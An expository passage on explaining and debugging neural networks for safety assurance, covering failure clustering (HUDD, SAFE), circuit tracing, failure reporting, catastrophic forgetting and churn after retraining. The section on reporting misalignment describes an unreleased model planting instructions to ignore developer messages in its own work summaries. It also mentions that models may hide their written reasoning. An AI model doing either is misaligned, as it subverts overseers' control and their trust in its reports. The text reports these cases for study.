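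Even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are. A highlighted eyelid could mean that the network relies on its shape, its shadow or its distance from the pupil, and each would lead to different failures. People have to compare many maps to infer the cause. Fahmy and colleagues describe a classifier that labels most female doctors as nurses. Engineers might notice that the misclassified doctors have long hair, suspect that the training set contains too few female doctors and add more. But this approach is laborious and error-prone when a person must inspect the maps for hundreds or thousands of failures.

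### Grouping failures that resemble one another

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) automates part of that comparison. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, describe its aim as grouping the images whose errors arise from common subsets of neurons. The method works as follows:

1. It computes LRP relevance scores for the neurons in every layer, for each test image that the network got wrong.
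2. It measures the distance between every pair of failures by comparing their scores, and repeatedly merges the closest images or groups into clusters.
3. It keeps the clusters from the layer in which they are most cohesive.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and decide what they have in common.
5. From a pool of new, unlabelled images, HUDD selects those closest to the clusters. Engineers label them, and the network retrains on them together with the original training data.

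HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a carmaker may lack if it bought the network from a supplier. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative called SAFE, which is "black-box" because it doesn't need this access. SAFE passes the failure images through a different network, VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet. It reduces VGG-16's description of each image to 256 numbers and looks for dense clusters of failures with similar descriptions. Engineers then inspect the clusters and retrain the original network much as they would with HUDD.

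The researchers tested both methods on six networks. Four perform tasks for IEE, a supplier of in-car sensors, and use simulated images of eyes or faces. The other two use real photographs. SAFE's cluster counts are medians over ten runs, except for the single result for the facial-landmark network.

| Task | Test images | Failures | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 132,630 | 5,371 | 16 | 25 |
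| Eyes open or closed | 4,232 | 506 | 14 | 26 |
| Head pose | 2,825 | 1,580 | 17 | 24 |
| Facial landmarks | 2,825 | 1,554 | 71 | 64 |
| Eyeglasses | 5,276 | 838 | 14 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 12,631 | 2,317 | 20 | 9 |

The simulator records the head angle, gaze angle and other settings behind each image, so the clusters could be checked objectively. Attaoui and colleagues listed values that they expected to cause failures, such as a head turned as far as it goes or a gaze on the border between two classes. They counted a cluster as explanatory if, within it, one of these settings varied less than half as much as across all the failures and averaged close to a listed value. For the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, 86% to 100% of SAFE's clusters met this standard, compared with 57% to 88% of HUDD's. SAFE's clusters also covered more of the listed values.

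People could usually recognise the common feature, too. The team showed images from SAFE's clusters to 19 doctoral students, who chose descriptions from a list. They chose correctly 89% of the time with five images from a cluster and 74% of the time with 15, although the difference was not statistically significant in such a small group.

These results support using the clusters to sort through failures. An engineer can look at about 120 head-pose images instead of 1,580 and is less likely to overlook a rare group. The results are weaker evidence that each cluster corresponds to a cause. One method divided the eyeglasses detector's failures into 2 clusters and the other into 14, so the number of "root causes" depends heavily on the method. Clusters also did better on the check if they matched causes the researchers already suspected. The facial-landmark network's failures often depend on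 combinations of settings, such as a head position and a light angle that together cast a shadow, and the researchers could not list the unsafe values in advance, so they left that network out of the check.

A single new failure is even harder to explain. In a worked example for head pose, SAFE needed nine similar failures to recognise a dense region. The engineers with one missed stop sign would have to collect more failures like it before the method could group them, and they would have to guess which failures count as similar.

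### Why a cluster gives the "when" but not the "why"

Fahmy and colleagues define a root cause as the source of a defect, such that removing it removes or reduces the defect. For neural networks, they use root cause analysis in a much weaker sense, to mean characterising the inputs that lead to errors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) likewise treats each root cause found by HUDD as a usage scenario in which the network is likely to fail. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) more cautiously calls the shared characteristics of a cluster "plausible causes".

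Suppose a cluster contains 60 misclassified faces, all turned to the left. The network may rely on both eyes being visible, the training set may contain too few left-turned faces, or the faces may lie so close to the border between "straight" and "left" that their labels are almost arbitrary. More training images would probably help in the second case but might do little in the others. SAFE cannot distinguish between these causes because it uses the failing network only to identify which images failed, then groups those images by the features VGG-16 extracts from them. HUDD uses the failing network's own neurons, but its result is still a set of images for people to interpret.

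Engineers also can't predict failures well from the cluster alone. Every face in it is turned left, but if the test set contains 1,000 left-turned faces, the network handled 940 of them correctly and failed on only 6%. To find what separates the 60 failures from the 940 successes, engineers need to compare the two groups or generate new images that vary one setting at a time. Attaoui and colleagues mention earlier methods that do something similar, using a simulator and decision trees to identify the less safe parts of the input space. Engineers can use the resulting conditions to predict failures, but only for images that the simulator can generate.

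Some clusters did lead to a real cause. In one cluster of gaze failures, the eyes were looking at the middle of the image, but none of the gaze network's eight possible answers was "middle centre". Retraining with those eight labels could not have produced the right answer. Engineers could identify this cause because it was in the specification, which people can read. Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE cannot determine the underlying cause automatically. They advise engineers to look for major defects of this kind before retraining, and to change the network's design if accuracy does not improve enough.

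The retraining results show how much the diagnosis contributed. The table gives test-set accuracy before and after retraining. The last column gives the results when the researchers chose the additional images at random.

| Task | Before | After SAFE | After HUDD | After random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.74% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 96.29% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
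| Head pose | 44.07% | 69.58% | 68.13% | 66.30% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 79.17% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.14% | 97.04% | 96.67% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.47% | 93.03% | 92.73% |

SAFE did best on every task. But for the last four networks in the table, randomly chosen images produced between 84% and 96% of SAFE's improvement, so most of the gain came from further training on additional images rather than from the clusters. The clusters made more difference for the eye network, where random choice achieved about half the gain, and for the gaze network, where random choice slightly reduced accuracy. These figures measure changes in overall accuracy, which can rise even if the retrained network gets some images wrong that it previously got right.

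Unlike HUDD and SAFE, other methods try to locate the neurons or weights responsible for a failure and change them directly. But as the toy sign detector showed, changes at many different places in the network could correct the known failures.

### Tracing circuits in language models

The most detailed explanations of individual outputs come from research on language models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute that approximates part of the model's internal computation using a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret than neurons in superposition. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others and, eventually, the output.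 They then tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as expected.

One of their cases is the familiar failure in which the model invents an answer. They found features that lead the model to decline to answer by default, and others that respond to well-known names and suppress the refusal. A familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model has not learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model also made up an answer about a person it had no information on.

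This explanation comes much closer to what assurance needs than a cluster of images. It predicts that the model should invent answers more often about well-known people it has learned little about, which engineers could test. It also identifies a place to intervene. But suppressing the same features everywhere would probably make the model refuse questions it currently answers correctly, so the explanation does not yet provide a safe fix.

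The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Anthropic added that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. An engineer could not work through a list of 1,580 failures this way.

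Another approach is to train models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron had few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They showed that these circuits were both necessary and sufficient for the tasks. A behavior traced to such a circuit has a location in the model, somewhat as a fault has a location in ordinary code. However, the researchers said that keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights was an unsolved challenge, and widely used language models are far larger.

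The reasons a language model gives when asked, and the reasoning steps that many models write before answering, may not show how the model produced its answer. In the circuit-tracing study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining one path that approximated the sum with another that determined its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may also learn to omit, shape or hide their written reasoning. Engineers can use such reasoning as a lead, but they need independent evidence that it caused the output.

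### Reporting behaviour before anyone can explain it

Developers must therefore decide whether to report a failure they cannot yet explain. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intended. The framework includes six reports. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*, the company intends to publish reports quickly "even when we haven't fully explained or mitigated the behavior".

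Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that under its policy, OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organisations, will take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details.

In one of the six cases, an unreleased model inserted instructions, including directions to ignore messages from the developer, into summaries of its own earlier work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents reflected insufficient internal controls and capabilities that had grown faster than the company expected. These factors help explain why OpenAI did not prevent or catch the behaviour sooner, but not why this model produced those instructions.

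Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from the reports either. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI cautions that the reports describe individual instances, are not a complete account and should not be used as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. Early disclosure still lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. If OpenAI waited for a full explanation before releasing reports, it might never publish some of them.

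### Does assurance need explanations at all?

Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argue that high-stakes uses call for models that people can understand. Rudin argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would amount to the model itself. She recommends using interpretable models from the start. This is easiest when the inputs are already meaningful, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions. The individual pixels of a camera image are not meaningful in this way, so the designers of a pedestrian detector have fewer alternatives to a black box.

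Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants explanations but expects them to come from better tools. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set a goal for such tools to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Circuit-tracing results from the same year as the essay suggest that this goal was ambitious.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. They relied on trials that measured benefits and harms. London argues that medical AI should likewise have to be shown to be accurate and reliable, and that demanding explanations could lead hospitals to prefer a less accurate system. Similarly, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability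 in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam consider current explanations of individual decisions too unreliable to be reassuring and recommend rigorous validation instead.

Burton's safety requirement for automated driving is compatible with this position, because engineers can estimate the probability that a network meets its guarantees without knowing why it sometimes does not. The difficulty is that the estimate depends on how often each condition occurs:

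P(failure) = Σ P(c) · P(failure | c)

The sum runs over the conditions c. Suppose a gaze detector fails on 20% of images in which the driver's head is turned as far as it goes, and on 1% of all others. If such images make up 1% of the test set, the overall failure rate is about 1.2%. If they make up 10% of the images in city driving, the rate there is 2.9%. Fahmy and colleagues point out that the simulator used for their gaze detector produces very few images at the extreme head angles, so a high average accuracy could hide this problem. They add that under ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of the current ISO 21448, engineers may set quantitative targets, but meeting them is not sufficient.

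Engineers can deal with this example if they know when the network fails, even if they do not know what happens inside it. They can test extreme head angles separately, estimate how often they occur on the road, and have the system report that it cannot determine the driver's gaze at those angles. London's argument therefore holds up well for a network that stays the same and operates in conditions engineers have tested thoroughly.

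The comparison with aspirin is less convincing once the engineers retrain the network. A trial of aspirin remains relevant because later patients take the same compound, whereas retraining changes the network that the engineers tested. Without an explanation of how the old network recognised stop signs, they cannot check whether the new one still does it in the same way, so they must measure its behaviour again.

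## How does fixing one failure by retraining change other behaviour?

Retraining on a missed stop sign changes weights that the network also uses for other images. Engineers can estimate how much a single small training step will change the output for any other image, and this estimate explains why only some repairs do harm.

### The effect of one training step on another input

Let f(x, w) be the score that a network with weights w gives to image x, where a higher score means "pedestrian". A gradient step on x, as described earlier, changes the weights to

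w⁺ = w − η∇L(x)

Now take a different image, x′, which plays no part in the step. Its score changes because its weights have changed. For a small step, the change is approximately

f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w) ≈ −η ⟨∇f(x′), ∇L(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The loss depends on the weights only through the score, so ∇L(x) equals L′ · ∇f(x), where L′ is how fast the loss rises as the score for x rises. This gives the form that He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, derive:

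change at x′ ≈ −η · L′ · ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩

The step size η sets how far all the weights move. L′ measures how quickly the loss changes with the score on x. It is negative if the score should rise, and close to zero if the network already gives the right answer with confidence. Each gradient lists how much each weight affects one image's score, so the inner product is large and positive when the same weight changes raise both scores. It is negative when changes that raise one score lower the other, and zero when the two scores depend on different weights or the effects cancel.

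The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step size. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to language models, gives a version for classifiers with many labels. This version has an extra factor because the probabilities must sum to one, so raising one label's probability lowers the others.

Retraining takes thousands of steps, and the total change at x′ is the sum of their effects. The overlaps can also change during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that they stay nearly constant in very wide networks trained with small steps. For language models, it relies on a weaker finding by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland, that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), compares this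 kind of theory to physics, in that it uses approximations to explain typical behaviour and offers few strict guarantees. Engineers can therefore use the formula to understand damage from retraining, but not to certify that retraining will cause none.

### A worked example with two weights

The formula is exact for a linear model. For example, a toy detector describes each image by two numbers, multiplies them by the weights (−0.5, 0.2) and adds the results. A positive score means "pedestrian". Image A = (1, 2) shows a pedestrian but scores −0.1, so the detector misses it. Images B = (2, 1) and C = (2, −1) show no pedestrian, and the detector classifies both correctly.

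In a linear model, the gradient of the score is the image itself. A training step on A therefore adds a multiple of A to the weights, and the overlap between two images is their inner product.

| Image | Overlap with A | Score before | After adding 0.1 × A | After adding 0.25 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a pedestrian | 5 | −0.1 (wrong) | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| B, no pedestrian | 4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 (wrong) |
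| C, no pedestrian | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Both steps repair A. The larger one also breaks B, which the detector had handled correctly, while C's score stays the same because C has no overlap with A. If the step adds m times A, A scores −0.1 + 5m and B scores −0.8 + 4m. The repair works once m exceeds 0.02, and B breaks once m exceeds 0.2, so a fairly wide range of steps repairs A without breaking B. B's margin, the distance between its score and the decision boundary at zero, matters as much as the overlap. If B had started at −1.5 instead of −0.8, the larger step would have raised its score only to −0.5, and the detector would still have handled it correctly.

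Damage therefore depends on overlap, step size and margin. It is not inevitable, but sometimes no step can repair one image without breaking another. Suppose the detector must also reject a statue, D = (1, 2.4), which currently scores −0.02. A is about 0.11 × B + 0.79 × D, so its score is always the same mixture of their scores. If B and D both score below zero, A does too, so no choice of two weights can classify all three correctly, and any repair of A must break B or D. A model with more weights, or with a third number describing each image, could avoid the conflict.

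### How far the effect spreads in real networks

Neural networks are non-linear, which limits how far the effect spreads. He and Su trained networks with ReLU activations on artificial data and measured how much a training step on one point changed the prediction at another. The effect was larger when the points were closer together, with correlations between distance and effect of −0.97 and −0.92 on two datasets. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14, so a step could strongly affect distant points too. He and Su call the behaviour of the non-linear networks local elasticity.

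Their analysis of a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights suggests why. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an image does not contribute to any change in the output for that image. In this network, a training step on image x therefore changes the output for image x′ by the amount it would in a linear model, multiplied by the fraction of neurons active for x that are also active for x′. If 500 neurons are active for a stop sign and 50 of those are also active for a pedestrian, a training step on the stop sign changes the pedestrian's score a tenth as much as it would in a linear model.

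*Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) explains this more intuitively. Training on a leopard strengthens a pathway of features that tigers share and brown bears mostly do not, so it changes a tiger's scores more than a bear's. This is partly reassuring for the carmaker, because training on a new stop sign should have little effect on lane markings. The training is most likely to cause errors on images that look like the new sign, such as other red signs and advertisements. Telling these apart from stop signs matters most, and they may already lie close to the decision boundary.

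Local elasticity is a tendency observed in experiments, and it does not limit the damage to any particular image. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing even one weight can affect outputs everywhere. Retraining is not guaranteed to fix the known failures or to avoid new ones. They also warn that a second repair can undo the first, as the worked example shows. Suppose that, after the larger step breaks B, the engineers correct it by subtracting 0.3 × B from the weights. B then scores −1.3, but A falls back to −0.05 and the detector misses the pedestrian again. Subtracting only 0.15 × B would have left both right, with A at 0.55 and B at −0.55.

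### Catastrophic forgetting

The engineers could make that second correction because they had B and knew the right answer for it. If they retrain only on new images, the loss doesn't include errors on the old ones, so no later step corrects them. Those errors can grow until the network has lost most of its ability to do the old task. This extreme case of the effect in the worked example is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989, under the name catastrophic interference.

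In language models, the loss can be large. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-following models on one new task each, then measured their accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and the safe handling of harmful requests. One new task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Countdown by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average accuracy on the other tasks by 36.4 points. In a separate conversation test, judges preferred Llama's replies to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before the training and never afterwards.

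The same experiments show that a model can learn a new task without losing this much accuracy on others. Chen and colleagues also trained the same model on Countdown by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. Its accuracy rose by 60.4 points on Countdown and by half a point on the other tasks.

Step size mattered as it did for A and B. In supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, a smaller step size reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even when the researchers trained it for ten passes through the data instead of two. In the toy detector, a range of step sizes repaired A and spared B, but the researchers found none in these runs that reduced forgetting and still reached that accuracy.

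Engineers who repair a perception network usually keep the old training data when they retrain it, as the methods HUDD and SAFE do. This makes the network less likely to forget most of what it learned. But it can still start making errors on an old image whose annotation contributes little to a loss summed over millions of examples, or on an image that was never in the training set.

### Differences between training runs

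A retrained network can also differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the repair. Pairs of the 50 ResNet-50 networks described earlier, which differed only in their random seed, disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images. Retraining from scratch can introduce the same random variation. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to avoid full retraining, since the new network may differ drastically from the one the engineers wanted to fix and may lose properties they wanted to keep. Fine-tuning starts from the old weights instead of random ones, but some randomness remains because it still visits the examples in a random order.

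Researchers call the disagreement between two versions of a model churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) defines it as the expected share of inputs on which the two give different predictions, and shows that it cannot exceed the sum of their error rates:

churn ≤ error rate of model 1 + error rate of model 2

Two models that are each 95% accurate on 10,000 images make 500 errors each. If they give the same wrong answers on the same images, churn is zero. If they fail on entirely different images, they disagree on 1,000 images, or 10%, and replacing one model with the other corrects 500 errors and introduces 500 new ones. The ResNet-50 networks had error rates of about 24%, so their churn could have been as high as about 48%. The measured 16% was well below that limit, but it could not have been calculated from their accuracy.

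When a model is retrained, random differences can change its predictions more than new data does. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) compared models after changes to the random seed with models after updates to the training data. Accuracy barely varied, but individual predictions were generally more sensitive to changes in the model, such as the seed, than to the data updates. This result applies to the datasets and update sizes tested, and a repair that adds thousands of images of one kind could have a different effect.

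Measurements of churn can also depend on how the data are divided into training and test sets. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) examined how predictions change when a model learns from a different sample of the same data. The researchers repeated the experiment with three divisions of the data, training ten networks for each combination of method and dataset. For ordinary training on one dataset, the measured rate of changed labels varied by 5.6 percentage points across the three divisions. Methods that resample the training data reduced churn in all three, but averaging several networks trained from different seeds, a common way to steady predictions, did not reduce it consistently.

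Randomness can also make the engineers' repair for the missed stop sign look successful. If the sign lies close to the decision boundary, a new seed alone might be enough for the network to recognise it. The engineers can check by retraining several networks on the old data only. If four out of ten of these also recognise the sign, one success with the new images is weak evidence that the images helped. The engineers can also use these control runs to measure how many old images change labels by chance, as a baseline for judging the damage done by the repair.

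### Changes to the data and the objective

Other changes in behaviour follow from what the engineers asked for. Suppose they want fewer missed pedestrians and multiply the loss on every pedestrian image by a weight k. Consider images so dark that a fraction p of them show a pedestrian, with nothing in the pixels to tell which. Ordinary training is best served by a predicted probability of p. With the extra weight, the prediction q that minimises the loss becomes

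q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If p is 0.2 and k is 5, q is about 0.56, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now reports a pedestrian in every such image. It detects the pedestrians in the 20% of these images where it used to miss them, and raises false alarms on the 80% that it used to get right. More generally, the detector switches from "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" for all images with p between 1/(1 + k) and 0.5.

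These errors would appear even if the network fitted its data perfectly and training involved no randomness. A smaller step size would not prevent them, because they result from the new objective. The engineers may accept this trade-off, since a missed pedestrian is usually worse than needless braking, but they should do so deliberately. Adding more pictures of pedestrians has a similar effect to adding weight, so a team that only meant to supply examples of an unusual case can also change the detector's answers on ambiguous images.

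New data can also contradict old data. Annotators may have labelled a faded stop sign as background one year and as a sign the next. Tanno and colleagues look for such conflicts by training a network further on its failures and checking which of the original training examples it then predicts less well. Those examples conflict with the repair. In the simplest version of their method, the score for each training example is an inner product between its gradient and the gradient of the failures, rescaled to allow for how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. This is the same overlap as in the worked example, and engineers can use it to choose which annotations to inspect before they retrain. The method assumes that the failure comes from bad training data. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that it can have other causes, which their work does not address.

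A single retraining run often combines interference, randomness and a shift in the objective, so engineers see only their combined effect. They can use control runs to separate out the random part, and can measure much of the objective's effect by training on the old data with the new weighting. Distinguishing the causes is worth the extra runs because the remedies differ; for example, a smaller step may help with interference but not with contradictory annotations.

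### What predicts forgetting

If engineers could tell how much a model had forgotten without testing everything it used to do, they could stop a harmful retraining run early. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose such a measure. They compare the old model's output probabilities, π₀, with the new model's, π, on inputs from the new task only:

D = average over inputs x of Σ π₀(y | x) · log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

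The sum runs over the possible outputs y. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If the old model gave two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a new model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence from the old one of about 0.04, and one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of about 0.23.

The researchers first used a small network that they could retrain many times. It learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. The table shows how well different quantities accounted for this decline. An R² of 1 would mean a simple curve fitted the results perfectly.

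| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old model on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in the weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in the neurons' outputs (squared distance) | 0.55 |
| Sum of the absolute changes in the weights | 0.34 |

The weak results for the weights fit the formula, in which the direction of the weight change matters as well as its size. In the toy detector, adding any multiple of (1, −2) to the weights leaves B's score unchanged. An engineer cannot assume that small weight changes will produce only small changes in behaviour.

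Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reducing the divergence reduces forgetting. Their digit task accepts any even digit as the answer for an even number, so many sets of labels are equally correct. They calculated which set would change the network's predictions least and trained the network on it. The network forgot less than with any other method they tried, including reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the network was very small. For language models with 3 billion parameters, the fit between divergence and forgetting was looser, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers say they cannot yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and do not know whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

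Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in their own fine-tuned models. Reinforcement learning did produce less of both, as Shenfeld and colleagues had found, but the relationship was much less regular among models fine-tuned on example answers. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a divergence of 25.0 after training on instruction-following and lost 3.0 points on other tasks. After training on general-knowledge questions, its divergence was only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise, but an engineer who relied on divergence alone would have chosen the version that forgot more.

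Both studies measure average forgetting, but a safety engineer needs to know which answers will break. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for ways to predict this in five updates to openly available language models. The old model's margin helps to some extent. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the old model had been less confident in a randomly drawn answer that broke than in one that survived 74% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a set of programming problems, the range was 44% to 64%, although each update broke only 10 to 17 of those answers. Sheng and Lu also compared several measures of how far the two versions differed on a given input. None was best for every task and update, and combining them rarely beat the best single measure.

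### Effects on the rest of the system

Retraining a detector also affects components that nobody retrained. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, summarises the general problem as "changing anything changes everything". If engineers add an input to a model or alter the distribution of an existing one, training can change the weights on all the others. Changing the learning settings or the selection of data can have the same effect. Models often feed their outputs to other models, so a change in one can spread through the system.

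Suppose a car's tracking software accepts a pedestrian only after the detector scores them above 0.7 in three consecutive frames. Retraining lowers the typical score for distant pedestrians from 0.8 to 0.65. A detector test that counts every score above 0.5 as correct shows no new errors, but the tracker now does not accept these pedestrians until they are closer. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) says industry is interested in reducing churn partly because changed predictions can disrupt software built around an earlier model in this way without improving accuracy.

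Sculley and colleagues observe that when a system combines several models, improving one can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. Suppose a camera network and a radar each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, but only one pedestrian is missed by both. Retraining halves the camera network's misses to 50, but the radar also misses five of those. The car now fails to detect five people instead of one, even though the camera network does better on its own test. A safety case that relies on the radar as a backup depends on the two sensors rarely failing together, so engineers have to check this again after retraining the camera network.

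### Why engineers cannot list what will break

Interference can occur even in a model that is not a black box, such as the toy detector, which has only two weights that anyone can read. But because the detector is so simple, engineers can work out exactly which images' scores changed sign. After the larger step, its weights are (−0.25, 0.7). Among images whose first number is positive, the score changed from negative to positive for exactly those whose second number is between about 0.36 and 2.5 times the first. If the two numbers were an object's width and height, the engineers could check which real objects have those proportions and whether any are not pedestrians.

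Retraining a large network also changes the labels of a definite set of images, but nobody knows how to describe that set in terms of objects, weather or light. The gradient for a stop sign is a list of millions of numbers, and engineers cannot tell from it that the repair will affect, say, red umbrellas in the rain. They can compute the overlap between the sign's gradient and that of any image they have, then compare the predicted change with that image's margin. This may help them choose images to watch or add to the training data before retraining. After retraining, running the network on those images shows exactly which labels changed, and takes less work.

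Engineers can do neither calculation for images they do not have. If the dataset contains no electric scooters, they cannot compute a scooter's overlap with the new stop sign or check the retrained network's output for it. A network also lacks the interfaces that help programmers trace what a change affects, so engineers have to find the affected behaviour by testing.

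## How often does retraining break what worked, and when does it matter for safety?

After retraining, engineers can compare the old and new networks' answers image by image. If they compare only overall accuracy, they can miss a large number of new failures, even when accuracy has risen.

### Negative and positive flips

Each test image falls into one of four groups: both networks get it right, both get it wrong, only the new network gets it right (a positive flip), or only the old network gets it right (a negative flip). The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test images, and the positive flip rate (PFR) is defined the same way for positive flips. Churn, the measure of disagreement described earlier, includes both kinds of flip as well as changes from one wrong answer to another.

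The old network's accuracy is the share of images that both networks get right plus the NFR. The new network's accuracy is that same share plus the PFR. Subtracting one from the other gives

new accuracy − old accuracy = PFR − NFR

Accuracy therefore rises by one percentage point whether retraining fixes 100 images out of 10,000 and breaks none, or fixes 600 and breaks 500. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation and illustrates it with two updates to a toy classifier. Both updates change its accuracy by the same amount, but one breaks one sample in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

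Every negative flip is an error by the new network, so the negative flip rate (NFR) cannot exceed the new error rate. If the new network is wrong on 1% of a test set, then at most 1% of the set can be cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. But all of those errors could be new, and the accuracy figures alone cannot rule that out.

### New errors in a better attack detector

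TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on assuring autonomous vehicles, found a clear case in a network that labels sessions of computer traffic as clean or as attacks. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which used about a million sessions from a public dataset, CICIDS2017. The engineers trained the network on 40% of the data, then retrained it on that part together with another 40%. They tested both versions on the remaining 170,603 sessions.

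Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the first version had classified correctly. The project called these errors regression faults, after the regression tests that programmers run to check whether a fix has broken something else.

The number of sessions that retraining fixed follows from the identity above:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
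|---|---|---|
| Errors before retraining | 2.3% of 170,603 | 3,920 |
| Errors after retraining | 1% of 170,603 | 1,710 |
| Net reduction | 3,920 − 1,710 | 2,210 |
| Sessions fixed | 2,210 + 784 | about 3,000 |
| New failures as a share of remaining errors | 784 / 1,710 | about 46% |

Retraining fixed nearly four sessions for each one it broke, but almost half of the errors after retraining were new. Both figures are estimates because the published accuracies are rounded. If the accuracy reported as 99% was between 98.5% and 99.5%, retraining fixed between about 2,100 and 3,900 sessions, and new failures made up between 31% and 92% of the errors after retraining.

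If the retrained network's errors were independent of the old network's, about 97.7% of them, or 1,670, would have fallen on sessions that the old network got right. The actual number was 784, about half of that, so the two networks failed on the same sessions more often than chance would predict. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show how many of the 784 errors came from the additional data and how many from random differences between training runs.

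### Flip rates in image classifiers

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured negative flips for several kinds of update to ImageNet classifiers. The table gives their error rates and negative flip rates. The last two columns follow from the identity.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Negative flips | Positive flips | Images fixed per image broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
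| Same design and data, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% | 1.0 |
| Larger network of a similar design | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% | 1.9 |
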